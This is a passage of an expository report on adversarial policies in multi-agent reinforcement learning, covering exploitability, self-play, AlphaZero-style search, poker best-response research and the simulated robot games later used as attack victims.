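# Adversarial Policies in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Before the Go Attacks

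## Best responses, exploitability and self-play

An adversarial policy is a strategy that a learning program develops to beat one particular opponent using only legal moves, and it often loses to other opponents. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained a simulated robot goalkeeper that drops to the ground, never stands up, and still beats a kicker trained for hundreds of millions of steps. The kicker copes well enough with ordinary goalkeepers, which raises the question of how far a good record against normal opponents carries over to an opponent trained to beat it.

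Computer poker researchers were working on a version of that question in the early 2010s, and by 2022 others had studied it in chess and Go programs. The agent under attack is the *victim*, and the agent that learns to beat it is the *adversary*.

### Games, policies and equilibria

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. A player's *policy* (game theorists usually say *strategy*) gives a probability for each available action in every situation the player can face. Chess and Go have perfect information, so both players see everything. Poker does not, because some cards are hidden, and neither does rock-paper-scissors, because the players move at the same time. This difference affects what self-play can guarantee.

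Write $u(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for the average payoff to player 1 when the two players follow policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$; player 2 then gets $-u$. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies $(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$ from which neither player gains by changing alone:

$$u(\pi_1, \pi_2^*) \le u(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) \le u(\pi_1^*, \pi_2) \quad \text{for all } \pi_1, \pi_2.$$

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has at least one equilibrium. All of a game's equilibria give the same payoff $v$, called the value of the game. A player who follows an equilibrium policy therefore gets at least $v$ on average against any opponent.

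A *best response* is the policy that scores highest against one given, fixed opponent. *Exploitability* is what a policy gives up, relative to optimal play, when it meets its best response. For player 1 it is

$$e(\pi_1) = v - \min_{\pi_2'} u(\pi_1, \pi_2').$$

Researchers usually average this over the two seats. The value $v$ then cancels, which leaves the form that Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) use in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*:

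$$\text{exploitability} = \frac{\max_{\pi_1'} u(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} u(\pi_1, \pi_2')}{2}.$$

An exploitability of zero means that the pair of policies is an equilibrium. Because the value of the game cancels out, researchers can evaluate a player without solving the game.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. Against constant paper, this player loses half the games, draws a quarter and wins a quarter, for an average of −0.25. Constant rock only breaks even against this player, and constant scissors does worse, so paper is the best response and the player's exploitability is 0.25. Against an equilibrium player, who picks each move a third of the time, the same player averages 0 because every move wins, draws and loses equally often.

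| Player | Average score against a uniformly random player | Average score against the best response |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 |
| Rock 50%, paper 25%, scissors 25% | 0 | −0.25 |
| Always rock | 0 | −1 |

An equilibrium player cannot tell these three apart. It protects itself and makes no attempt to punish anyone.

The same thing happens with trained agents. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) used Leduc poker, a small version of poker with six cards and two betting rounds. They matched a near-perfect equilibrium player against an agent trained with a standard learning method. The equilibrium player won, but it won only about 30% of what a best response would have. An exact calculation showed that the trained agent was slightly more exploitable than a random player (2.39 per game against 2.37), which could not be inferred from the match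 score.

### Freezing one player

Finding a best response sounds like a problem for game theorists. Once the victim stops changing, though, it becomes an ordinary learning problem for a single agent. Gleave and colleagues describe the contest as a Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and a transition function $T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$ that gives the probabilities of the next state when the adversary does $a_\alpha$ and the victim does $a_\nu$. The adversary's reward is $R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s')$. Now hold the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ fixed. Its actions become one more source of chance in the world, and the adversary faces

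$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s'), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s).$$

Averaging over what the victim might do makes the trick more visible:

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu).$$

The left-hand side has no second player, which leaves a Markov decision process, the standard model of one agent acting in an uncertain environment. The optimal policy in this process is exactly a best response to the victim. For the rock-heavy player above, the process has only one state and three actions, with average rewards of 0 for rock, 0.25 for paper and −0.25 for scissors.

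Reinforcement learning methods are used for such problems when the learner has no description of the environment. The agent acts, collects rewards, and shifts its policy towards the actions that brought more reward in the long run. This suits an attacker, who may know the rules $T$ but not $T_\alpha$, because $T_\alpha$ also depends on how the victim plays. Against the rock-heavy player, a few hundred tries of each move would be enough to learn that paper is the best move.

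An attacker with *black-box* access sees only the victim's actions, while one with *gray-box* access can also run the victim's network on any input, without reading its weights. In both cases, the victim is assumed not to adapt during the attack. Gleave and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

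A learned adversary may fall short of the true best response, so its winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability. In a game with value zero, an adversary that wins 0.2 per game shows that exploitability is at least 0.2. Failure to win anything is weak evidence of low exploitability, since the attacker may just have trained the adversary badly. In large games, exploitability can only be bounded, because calculating it exactly requires going through the entire game tree. Timbers and colleagues put two-player no-limit Texas hold'em at around 10<sup>160</sup> decision points and Go at around 10<sup>170</sup>.

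### Self-play, with and without a guarantee

Most strong game-playing agents are trained through self-play, in which an agent plays against current or past copies of itself. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains that an agent learns almost nothing from a much weaker opponent, because it wins whatever it changes, whereas a copy of itself is always about the right strength. Self-play also seems to promise robustness, because if the agent has a weakness, its copy is rewarded for learning to exploit it.

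In the simplest version of self-play, each step finds a new agent $v_{t+1}$ that beats the current one, $v_t$. As Balduzzi and colleagues point out, this procedure assumes that an agent that beats $v_t$ also beats every earlier agent. The assumption holds in a *transitive* game, where each agent has a rating and the better-rated agent is favoured, as with Elo ratings in chess. It fails in rock-paper-scissors, where the procedure starts from rock, finds paper, then scissors, then rock again, and repeats this cycle forever. The agents remain equally exploitable throughout, even though each one beats the one before it.

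*Non-transitivity* is the general name for this pattern, where A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game between agents splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and they remark that few games are purely one or the other. They also observe that an agent that seems to be dominated may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has found yet. For example, ranking paper above rock looks correct in a population with no scissors players.

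In *fictitious play*, an idealised form of self-play that George Brown introduced in 1951, each player best-responds to the average of all the opponent's past moves. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that these averages converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose both players open with rock and, when two replies are equally good, stay with their current move. They then play 1 rock, 3 papers, 6 scissors, 9 rocks, 12 papers, and so on. They never stop switching moves, but each new move has a longer record to outweigh, so the runs lengthen and the share of each move approaches a third. The exploitability of the average policy is 0.30 after 10 rounds, 0.09 after 85, and a little under 0.03 after 976.

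Fictitious play can converge far more slowly than that. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs, for every whole number $k \ge 2$, a game in which the distance from equilibrium shrinks only in proportion to $t^{-1/k}$ after $t$ rounds. The game with 20 actions per player has $k = 4$, so halving the distance takes 16 times as many rounds. With 76 actions per player, $k = 8$ and halving the distance takes 256 times as many. For a learning agent, each round is an entire reinforcement learning problem.

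Practical self-play also departs from the ideal in ways unrelated to training time. The guarantee for fictitious play applies to the average of all past policies, but developers normally release the latest network. A self-play agent also learns only from the situations that its own games reach, and Timbers, Bard and colleagues warn in *Approximate Exploitability*, the 2022 conference version of the best-response work, that another opponent can take it outside those situations with entirely valid play. Gleave and colleagues add that training may settle in a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either side but a large one might.

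In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, Heinrich and Silver (2016) measured the exploitability of policies trained through self-play in Leduc poker. The policy learned by DQN, a standard method that had done well on Atari video games, stayed highly exploitable, and its average behaviour did not approach an equilibrium either. Heinrich and Silver's own method, which trains one network as a best response and a second to imitate the agent's average past behaviour, reduced exploitability to 0.06. They attributed DQN's failure partly to its experience, which was repetitive and covered a narrow range of situations.

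Plain self-play may not always fail when information is hidden. Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms over 7000 training runs in five hidden-information games, with exact exploitability for each. Methods descended from fictitious play and its relatives did no better than simple policy-gradient self-play, which adjusts action probabilities directly, when it had good settings and a built-in push towards randomness. They caution that four of their five games resemble one another and that every run stopped at 10 million steps.

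The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, which include chess and Go. Heinrich and Silver note the same of repeated best responses in finite games of this type. But their result assumes exact best responses, meaning a correct reply in every position that could arise, including those that never come up in training. Nobody can compute such responses for Go, so the guarantee does not extend to any actual Go program.

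### How an AlphaZero-style agent chooses a move

Most of the chess and Go programs in this report follow DeepMind's AlphaZero (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Game programs have long combined a search, which looks ahead as human players do in their heads, with an evaluation function, which scores each position (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). AlphaZero learns its evaluation using only the rules and games against itself. Its neural network takes in a position $s$ and outputs a pair $(\mathbf{p}, v)$, where $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each move and $v$ is the expected result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. People call the parts that produce these outputs the *policy network* and the *value network*, though in AlphaZero a single network produces both.

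Monte Carlo tree search then improves on the network's first guess. Each *simulation* starts from the current position and walks down the tree of possible continuations. At every position on the way it takes the move with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)},$$

where $Q$ is the average value found so far beyond that move, $P$ is the policy network's probability for it, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ is a constant. The search thus favours moves that have turned out well, that the policy network rates highly, or that it has barely tried. When the walk reaches a new position, the value network scores it and the score feeds back into the averages along the path. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training. In matches it plays the move with the most visits.

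Training closes the loop. After each self-play game, with final result $z$ and search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the program adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\|\theta\|^2.$$

The first term trains the value network to predict who wins, the second trains the policy network to imitate the search, and the third keeps the parameters small (its $c$ is a separate constant). A better network improves the search, which then gives the network something better to imitate. AlphaZero always plays against its own latest network. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, used the best version so far and replaced it only when a new version won 55% of their games.

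Two features of this design could help an attacker. First, the search uses the agent's own network to predict the opponent's replies, so it prepares for an opponent who plays as the agent would. Second, the search is very selective. Classical chess programs tried every move because, as Plaat explains, a harmless-looking one may conceal a deep attack. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, then a champion program, examined 70 million, and AlphaZero relied on its network to choose which ones to examine. If the network gives a strong reply a tiny probability, or is confidently wrong about the position that follows, the search may never run enough simulations there to correct the mistake.

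### Average strength, exploitability and the cost of an exploit

There are three ways to measure how good an agent is. Average strength is how well it does against some population of opponents, so it depends on who is in the population. Exploitability is how badly it does against its worst-case opponent. The third measure is how hard that opponent is to find.

Timbers and colleagues use two imaginary chess players to distinguish exploitability from playing strength. One is strong but loses to a particularly clever line of play, and the other always resigns. A best response beats both every time, so both are as exploitable as a player can be, even though the first is clearly better at chess.

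The example is less artificial than it looks, because anyone who finds one winning line against a program that always makes the same move in the same position can repeat that line indefinitely. Such a program is, roughly, either fully exploitable or not exploitable at all, and in a game as complex as Go it is almost certainly exploitable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) treat it as given that their victim has weaknesses, since perfect play is out of reach, though finding one is hard.

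The two chess players therefore differ in how much training an attacker needs to exploit them. An attacker learns to beat the resigner in one game, but might need millions to learn the clever line. Timbers and colleagues suggest judging an agent partly by how much training an adversary needs before it starts to win. Wang and colleagues also track the adversary's computation because, with enough of it, an attacker could simply train a stronger all-round player, whose wins would reveal no particular weakness in the victim. They look for a non-transitive result, in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some ordinary opponent, and that opponent beats the adversary.

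How hard an exploit is to find depends on both the victim and where the attacker starts searching. Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to remove exploits that are easy to find, because the agent's copies will have found them during training. The remaining exploits are those that this particular process missed. Gleave and colleagues expected their attack to work even on a victim in a local equilibrium, because their adversary starts from random behaviour, which is probably far from that of any opponent the victim has learned to handle.

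## Poker, 2011 to 2016: winning programs that lose to an opponent built for them

Poker researchers measured worst-case play long before most others did, largely because they were trying to build programs that play close to a Nash equilibrium. Opponents can soon infer the cards of a player who bets every strong hand and folds every weak one, so good play has to include bluffs at the right rate. This makes a Nash equilibrium the natural target in two-player poker, and exploitability measures how close a program has come to it.

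Match results were also a poor guide, because luck obscures differences in skill. The research centred on two-player Texas hold'em. One player puts in a forced bet, the big blind, and the other puts in half as much. Each gets two private cards, and five shared cards follow in three stages, with four rounds of betting. In *limit* hold'em the rules fix the size of every raise, while in *no-limit* hold'em players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Researchers state winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h). A player who folds every hand loses 1000 mbb as the big blind and 500 in the other seat, for an average of 750. Johanson's doctoral thesis, *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (2016), which collects much of this work, gives the standard deviation of a single hand of limit hold'em as about 6000 mbb. With that much variation, it can take over a million hands to establish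 that one player is 10 mbb/h better than another.

### Solving a smaller game

Limit hold'em has about 3.19 × 10<sup>14</sup> decision points, far too many for the equilibrium-finding methods of the 2000s. Developers therefore built a smaller game, solved it, and used the solution to play the real one. In *card abstraction*, they grouped hands of similar strength and potential, and the program played every hand in a group the same way. For no-limit hold'em they also used *bet abstraction*, which cut the thousands of possible bets to a handful, such as half the pot, the pot and all-in. If an opponent bets some other amount, the program has to treat it as one of the bets on its list, which researchers call *translation*.

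The most widely used solver was *counterfactual regret minimization*, a form of self-play without neural networks. At each decision point, the algorithm adds up how much better each action would have done than the choices actually made, then favours actions with positive totals. The average of each player's strategies approaches an equilibrium, much as in fictitious play. But this is an equilibrium of the small game, and an opponent can make moves outside it.

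### Opponents built from observed play

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) described an early version of the adversarial policy in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*. They typically observed a limit hold'em program for 5 million hands against an opponent that called and raised with equal probability, which forced the program into a wide range of situations. With the program's private cards visible, they counted its actions in each situation of a simplified version of the game and used the counts to model its strategy. Where they had no observations, they assumed that it would call. They then computed a best response to the model.

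The table gives results for four of the seven targeted programs. Positive numbers are winnings, in mbb/h, for the counter-strategy in that row. PsOpti4 and PsOpti6 together formed the program that won a 2006 competition. A60 and A80 were failed experiments, and CFR5 was an approximate equilibrium.

| Player | Against PsOpti4 | Against PsOpti6 | Against A60 | Against A80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built to beat PsOpti4 | 137 | −163 | −227 | −231 |
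| Built to beat PsOpti6 | −79 | 330 | −68 | −89 |
| Built to beat A60 | −442 | −499 | 2170 | −701 |
| Built to beat A80 | −312 | −281 | −557 | 1048 |
| CFR5 | 36 | 123 | 93 | 41 |

Each counter-strategy beat its own target and lost to the other three programs. A60 was so weak that the counter-strategy built for it won 2170 mbb/h against it, nearly three times what a player loses by folding every hand, yet A60 still beat all six counter-strategies built for other programs. CFR5 beat every opponent by modest amounts. The counter-strategy for PsOpti4, built from observation alone, won more than the 75 mbb/h of the best previously known exploit.

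Johanson and colleagues called these counter-strategies brittle and proposed a compromise. They solved a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability $p$ and can otherwise play freely. Setting $p = 1$ gives the best response to the model, and $p = 0$ gives an equilibrium. Intermediate values of $p$ produced counter-strategies that won slightly less against the target but were much harder to exploit.

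### An exact best response in limit hold'em

Counter-strategies like these came from a simplified game, so they could miss weaknesses that the simplification hid. An exact calculation has to cover the real game. The textbook method visits each of limit hold'em's 9.17 × 10<sup>17</sup> game states, which would take about ten years at three billion states a second. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) reduced this to about a day without approximation.

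Most of the gain came from organising the calculation around what both players can see, namely the betting and the shared cards. At any such point each player could hold one of up to 1326 private hands. The textbook method looks up the victim's strategy again for each hand the best responder might hold. That is wasted work, since the victim cannot see those cards and must play the same way whatever they are. The faster method looks the strategy up once and carries forward a list of numbers $r(h')$, the probability that the victim would reach this point with hand $h'$. When the hand ends, the value of holding $h$ is

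$$V(h) = \sum_{h'} r(h')\,u(h,h'),$$

where $u(h,h')$ is what the best responder wins or loses. The calculation then works back to the start. Wherever the best responder acts, it keeps the most valuable action for each private hand separately, and wherever the victim or the deck acts, it adds up the branches. Johanson and colleagues estimated that this change alone made the calculation about 110 times faster.

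They also used the structure of poker to speed up the computation. Only the order of the hands matters at a showdown, so after sorting them the program can track running totals of the victim's weaker and stronger hands instead of comparing every pair. This was 7.7 times faster, even with a correction for hands that share a card. Treating equivalent suits as interchangeable made the game tree 21.5 times smaller. The remaining work split into 24,570 independent parts of about 4.5 minutes each. That came to 76 processor-days, which 72 processors could finish in just over a day.

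With this tool and help from other developers, they measured the exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Rockhopper finished first, so the table lists each program's exploitability and its result against Rockhopper, both in mbb/h.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | 141 |
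| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Human professionals think a strong player should win at least 50 mbb/h, and a best response would win more than 2.5 times that from the least exploitable program here. The winning programs were also not the hardest to exploit. Rockhopper beat both versions of Hyperborean by 3 mbb/h or less and was more than twice as exploitable as either. PULPO, the second most exploitable of the seven, won the competition's other event, which rewarded total winnings against the whole field. Its developers had deliberately accepted more exploitability to get better results against weak opponents.

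Polaris, a University of Alberta program, had already beaten professionals. In 2008 it played six 500-hand matches against pairs of them, who played the same deals from opposite seats to cancel some of the luck. It won three, lost two and drew one. No single result was statistically significant on the raw score. Johanson later reanalysed five of the matches with methods that remove more of the luck and found four wins, three of them significant, and one loss, so the overall victory looks real. Yet the five strategies that Polaris switched between could each be exploited for 227 to 264 mbb/h, and Johanson called the program "shockingly exploitable by human standards". These figures apply to each strategy held fixed, and an opponent facing the full program would also have had to cope with the switching.

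When Johanson and colleagues kept running the solver on the same abstract game, the strategy's exploitability in that game kept falling, as theory predicts, but its exploitability in the real game fell quickly and then slowly rose. They described this as a kind of overfitting. Finer abstractions helped in their experiments, although earlier work on a toy poker game had found cases where a finer abstraction made the solution far more exploitable.

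Computing such a best response requires the victim's complete strategy. Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent without it would be unlikely to win as much as 135 mbb/h from the least exploitable program. The table therefore shows how much an attacker could win, but gives little indication of how hard a winning strategy would be to find. The 2007 counter-strategies are better evidence of that difficulty because they came from observed hands.

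### Local best response

The exact method does not scale to no-limit hold'em, which is vastly larger. *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced *local best response*, a substitute that needs much less computation. It plays ordinary hands against the program without computing a complete strategy in advance, and the result is its average winnings.

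Its main advantage is that it knows how the program would play every possible hand, which is roughly gray-box access. At the start of a hand it considers all private hands equally likely for the program, apart from those that include its own cards. Write $\pi(h)$ for the current probability of hand $h$, and $\sigma(s,h,a)$ for the probability that the program takes action $a$ with that hand in the public situation $s$. After each action by the program, Bayes' rule gives

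$$\pi(h) \leftarrow \frac{\pi(h)\,\sigma(s,h,a)}{\sum_{h'} \pi(h')\,\sigma(s,h',a)}.$$

Suppose the program holds one of two equally likely hands, and it bets 90% of the time with the first and 30% with the second. After it bets, the probability that it holds the first hand is 75%, and the probability that it holds the second is 25%. The same calculation works for all 1326 possible hands without grouping them.

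To choose an action without predicting the rest of the hand, the method then makes the crude assumption that both sides will check or call until the end unless the program folds at once. It goes through every possible set of remaining shared cards to find its probability $w$ of winning at the showdown. If the pot holds $P$ chips and calling takes $c$ more, calling is worth $wP - (1-w)c$ and folding is worth zero.

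A bet changes the calculation because the program may fold, and it will not fold every hand equally often. The probability of a fold is $f = \sum_h \pi(h)\,\sigma(s,h,\text{fold})$. If the program stays in, the method weights each hand by how often the program would have continued with it, and recalculates its winning probability as $w'$. For a bet of $b$ chips on top of any call, the value is

$$U(b) = fP + (1-f)\big[w'(P+b) - (1-w')(c+b)\big].$$

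Take a pot of 4 with nothing to call, where the method has a 0.5 chance of winning. Checking is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2.0. Now consider a bet of 4, which the program folds to 30% of the time. It tends to keep its better hands, so the chance of winning after a call drops to 0.45. Betting is worth

$$0.3 \times 4 + 0.7\,(0.45 \times 8 - 0.55 \times 4) = 1.2 + 0.98 = 2.18.$$

So the method bets. If the program calls, the bet is worth only 1.4 on average, less than a check, but the chance of winning the pot immediately more than makes up for the difference. The method scores every bet it is allowed to consider in this way and picks the best option, or folds if nothing scores above zero. After the program replies, the method repeats the calculation with the updated probabilities.

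### Programs that would do better to fold

Carnegie Mellon University's Baby Tartanian8 won the 2016 no-limit competition, followed by Slumbot and Act1, but the three programs were almost level, with fewer than 24 mbb/h separating the players in each of their one-on-one matches. Lisý and Bowling asked all three developers to take part and obtained Slumbot and Act1 in time. They did not test Baby Tartanian8 but expected it to be highly exploitable because its developers had simplified its strategy to fit the competition's disk limit. They added two older University of Alberta programs and a specially built one that used no card abstraction.

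The table shows how much local best response won, in mbb/h. In the columns for the last two betting rounds, it only checked or called before those rounds. The 56 bet sizes range from a twentieth of the pot to about 95 times the pot, plus all-in.

| Program | Fold or call only, all rounds | Pot and all-in bets added, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
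| Hyperborean 2013 | 1048 | 4040 | 5062 | 619 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3852 | 4675 | 574 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4020 | 3763 | 763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2597 | 3302 | 2429 |
| No card abstraction | −424 | −536 | 2403 | 1607 |

A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/h, and local best response at its best setting won far more than that from every program. Lisý and Bowling put the exploitability of the four competition programs above 3180 mbb/h with 97.5% confidence, more than four times the loss from always folding. By comparison, only 24 mbb/h separated the top programs. Even a version of local best response that could not bet, and only decided when to fold, won at least 407 mbb/h from each of the four competition programs.

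### Card abstraction and bet abstraction

An opponent could be exploiting the way a program groups hands or the way it interprets unfamiliar bets. Lisý and Bowling separated these by limiting local best response to bets already in the victim's abstract game, which meant the victim never had to interpret an unfamiliar one. Programs of this type had usually come close to equilibrium within their abstract games, so the remaining losses must have come mainly from card abstraction, the grouping of hands.

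The programs lost most of the total to bets that were on their own lists. Local best response won 4743 mbb/h from Hyperborean 2013 and 4789 from Hyperborean 2014 when it used only those bets. With all 56 bets it won 5062 and 4675, so unfamiliar bets added about 7% against the 2013 program and nothing against the 2014 one. Lisý and Bowling did not know the exact lists for Slumbot and Act1, but such lists almost always include pot-sized and all-in bets. These alone won 4020 from Slumbot, more than the full set did, and 2597 from Act1, 79% of the full set's winnings. The percentages cover only the weaknesses that this method found, and a better opponent might find a different mix of weaknesses.

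The specially built program had the opposite problem. It distinguished every hand, but its model of poker included only four actions: fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all-in. When opponents were restricted to the same four actions, even a full best response won only 90 mbb/h, and local best response lost 536. But with 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, local best response won 2403. It still won 1849 with just a minimum bet, all-in, and bets of two, four and eight times the pot. The program had no proper reply to a bet of four times the pot because its model did not include bets of that size.

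Randomising between neighbouring bets during translation reduced the loss only to 1981 mbb/h, with a wide margin of error. Developers could include fine detail about cards or about bets, but not both, and simplifying either left a large weakness. This program played with 100 big blinds per player and the others with 200, so their losses are not strictly comparable.

### How far short the lower bound can fall

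Like any approximate best response, local best response plays legal poker, so its winnings are a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, apart from sampling error. This bound can be far below the true value because the method looks only one action ahead.

A player who always calls is a good test of local best response because the best strategy against it is easy to work out. That strategy is to wait until all the cards are out, then go all-in if the chance of winning is above one half. This happens on half the hands, and the all-in bet wins three quarters of the time. With 200 big blinds at stake, the average gain is ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won nothing when Lisý and Bowling let it only fold or call. When they also allowed pot-sized and all-in bets in every round, it won only 34 big blinds per hand, because it went all-in as soon as it was ahead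 and sometimes fell behind later. When they allowed those bets only in the last two rounds, it won 49.

The same impatience explains the table's last column. Against Hyperborean 2013, winnings rose from 619 to 5062 mbb/h when local best response stopped betting in the first two rounds. Betting early can make the program fold hands that would have lost more later, or commit chips before the program's play has revealed much. Adding betting options can also reduce winnings, as it did against Slumbot, because the method may choose a bet that its crude forecast overrates. Timbers and colleagues cite the range of results against Slumbot, 496 to 3763 mbb/h, as evidence that the method is sensitive to its settings. They also mention another fixed strategy that beat local best response by 867 mbb/h under one choice of bets and lost to it by 46 under another. Their successor method replaces the crude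 forecast with a learned one.

This sensitivity also makes rankings less reliable. With the best setting for each opponent, local best response won less from Act1 than from the other three competition programs, although Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition. A different method might win more from Act1.

### How far the poker results reach

The case against abstraction is strongest in limit hold'em, where researchers can measure exploitability exactly. Johanson describes a solver that keeps its own strategy inside the abstraction but trains against an opponent who plays a best response in the real game. With the same abstraction, the usual solver reached an exploitability of 104 mbb/h and this one reached 37, though strategies of this kind tend to do worse in ordinary matches. In 2015 Johanson and three colleagues dropped abstraction. After 900 processor-years, their program, Cepheus,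 was exploitable for 0.986 mbb/h, so little that a human who played perfectly against it for a lifetime could not reliably detect the weakness.

The poker programs stored action probabilities for groups of hands that their developers had defined, so researchers could trace a loss to a particular grouping or a missing bet size. An AlphaZero-style Go agent has no such abstraction. It takes the exact board as input and may play any legal move. If it treats two different positions alike, its network learned to do so, and there is no list of groups to inspect. The poker research had shown that a program could beat professionals, or finish within a few mbb/h of the best in its field, and still lose heavily to an opponent built for it. It had not tested whether neural networks trained by self-play share that weakness.

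## Self-play agents and their known weaknesses, 2017 to 2019

In 2017 there was some reason to hope that neural networks trained by self-play would be harder to exploit than the poker programs, because they trained on the unsimplified game against opponents that improved as fast as they did. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a blog post on the company's StarCraft program, the developers of the 1992 backgammon program TD-Gammon had already used self-play to make it more robust.

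Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, applied self-play to simulated robots. They argued that agents can learn complicated skills by competing, even in a simple game. They released their trained agents, which Gleave and colleagues used as victims two years later.

### Wrestlers, runners and goalkeepers

Each robot was either an *ant*, with four legs and eight powered joints, or a *humanoid*, with 17 powered joints. The robots played four one-on-one games in a 3D physics simulator.

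| Game | Aim | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | Reach the far side before the opponent | +1000 for the winner and −1000 for the loser, or −1000 each if neither arrives |
| You Shall Not Pass | A runner tries to get past a blocker | Runner: ±1000. Blocker: +1000 for stopping the runner and ending on its feet, 0 for stopping it but falling, −1000 for failing |
| Sumo | Knock the opponent down or push it out of the ring | +1000 and −1000, or −1000 each for a draw |
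| Kick and Defend | A kicker tries to score past a goalkeeper | ±1000, plus 500 for a successful goalkeeper that touched the ball and 500 if it is still standing |

A blocker or goalkeeper received more reward if it stayed upright. Bansal and colleagues added the goalkeeper's bonuses because they made its defending look more realistic.

A robot that moves its joints at random will almost never score a goal, so at first there is nothing to learn from. Bansal and colleagues got around this by paying the agents for basic skills, such as standing and walking, early in training. If $s_t$ is this payment at step $t$, $R$ is the result of the game and $T$ is its last step, the agent's reward was

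$$r_t = \alpha_t s_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbb{1}[t = T]\,R,$$

where $\alpha_t$ fell to zero over roughly the first 10 to 15% of training. After that only the result counted. Agents that kept the extra payments throughout learned worse habits. One kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, and a properly trained goalkeeper stopped it easily.

Blockers learned to raise an arm to stop the runner, and runners learned to duck under it. Some wrestlers learned to charge, and one learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers learned to move quickly left and right near the ball to deceive the goalkeeper.

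Bansal and colleagues also tested a humanoid wrestler in wind, which it had not encountered in training. They set its observations of the opponent to zero and hit it with a gust every 50 steps for up to 500 steps. It stayed up for an average of 372 steps in the weakest wind and 123 in the strongest, compared with 179 and 95 for a humanoid trained only to walk. The comparison is loose because the walker was trying to walk, while the wrestler only had to stay standing in the ring. The wind also didn't adapt to the robot's behavior, as an adversary can by learning which pushes work.

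### Choosing opponents from the past

Always training against the opponent's latest version worked badly. One agent would get ahead early, and the other then lost so consistently that it never recovered. Bansal and colleagues got better results by drawing each opponent at random from older versions. This gave the weaker agent some games it could win and made the stronger one keep beating strategies it might otherwise have forgotten how to handle.

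They tested how far back to go by training four sumo agents for each body and playing them against one another. The remaining games were draws.

| Opponents used in training | Humanoid won | Humanoid lost | Ant won | Ant lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Most recent fifth of versions | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Most recent half | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
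| All versions | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

The ants did best when they trained against opponents drawn from the whole history of past versions, while the humanoids did hardly better that way than against the latest version alone. Bansal and colleagues suspected this was because an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so its opponent learns nothing from it. An untrained ant, by contrast, still gets in its opponent's way in a small ring.

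Every opponent in this comparison was also trained by self-play, so the table cannot show how the agents would fare against an opponent trained to beat them. Bansal and colleagues reported that agents trained for a very long time overfitted to their usual opponents and played poorly against others, such as those trained from a different random seed. They proposed training several policies together, which helped the humanoid wrestlers but made little difference to the ants.

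### Partners from another training run

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, put numbers on this kind of overfitting. They trained the same pair of agents several times, changing only the random seed, and then swapped partners. Player 1 from one run played 100 games with player 2 from every run, including its own. If $\bar D$ is the average reward of pairs that trained together and $\bar O$ the average for pairs that did not, the proportion lost is

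$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}.$$

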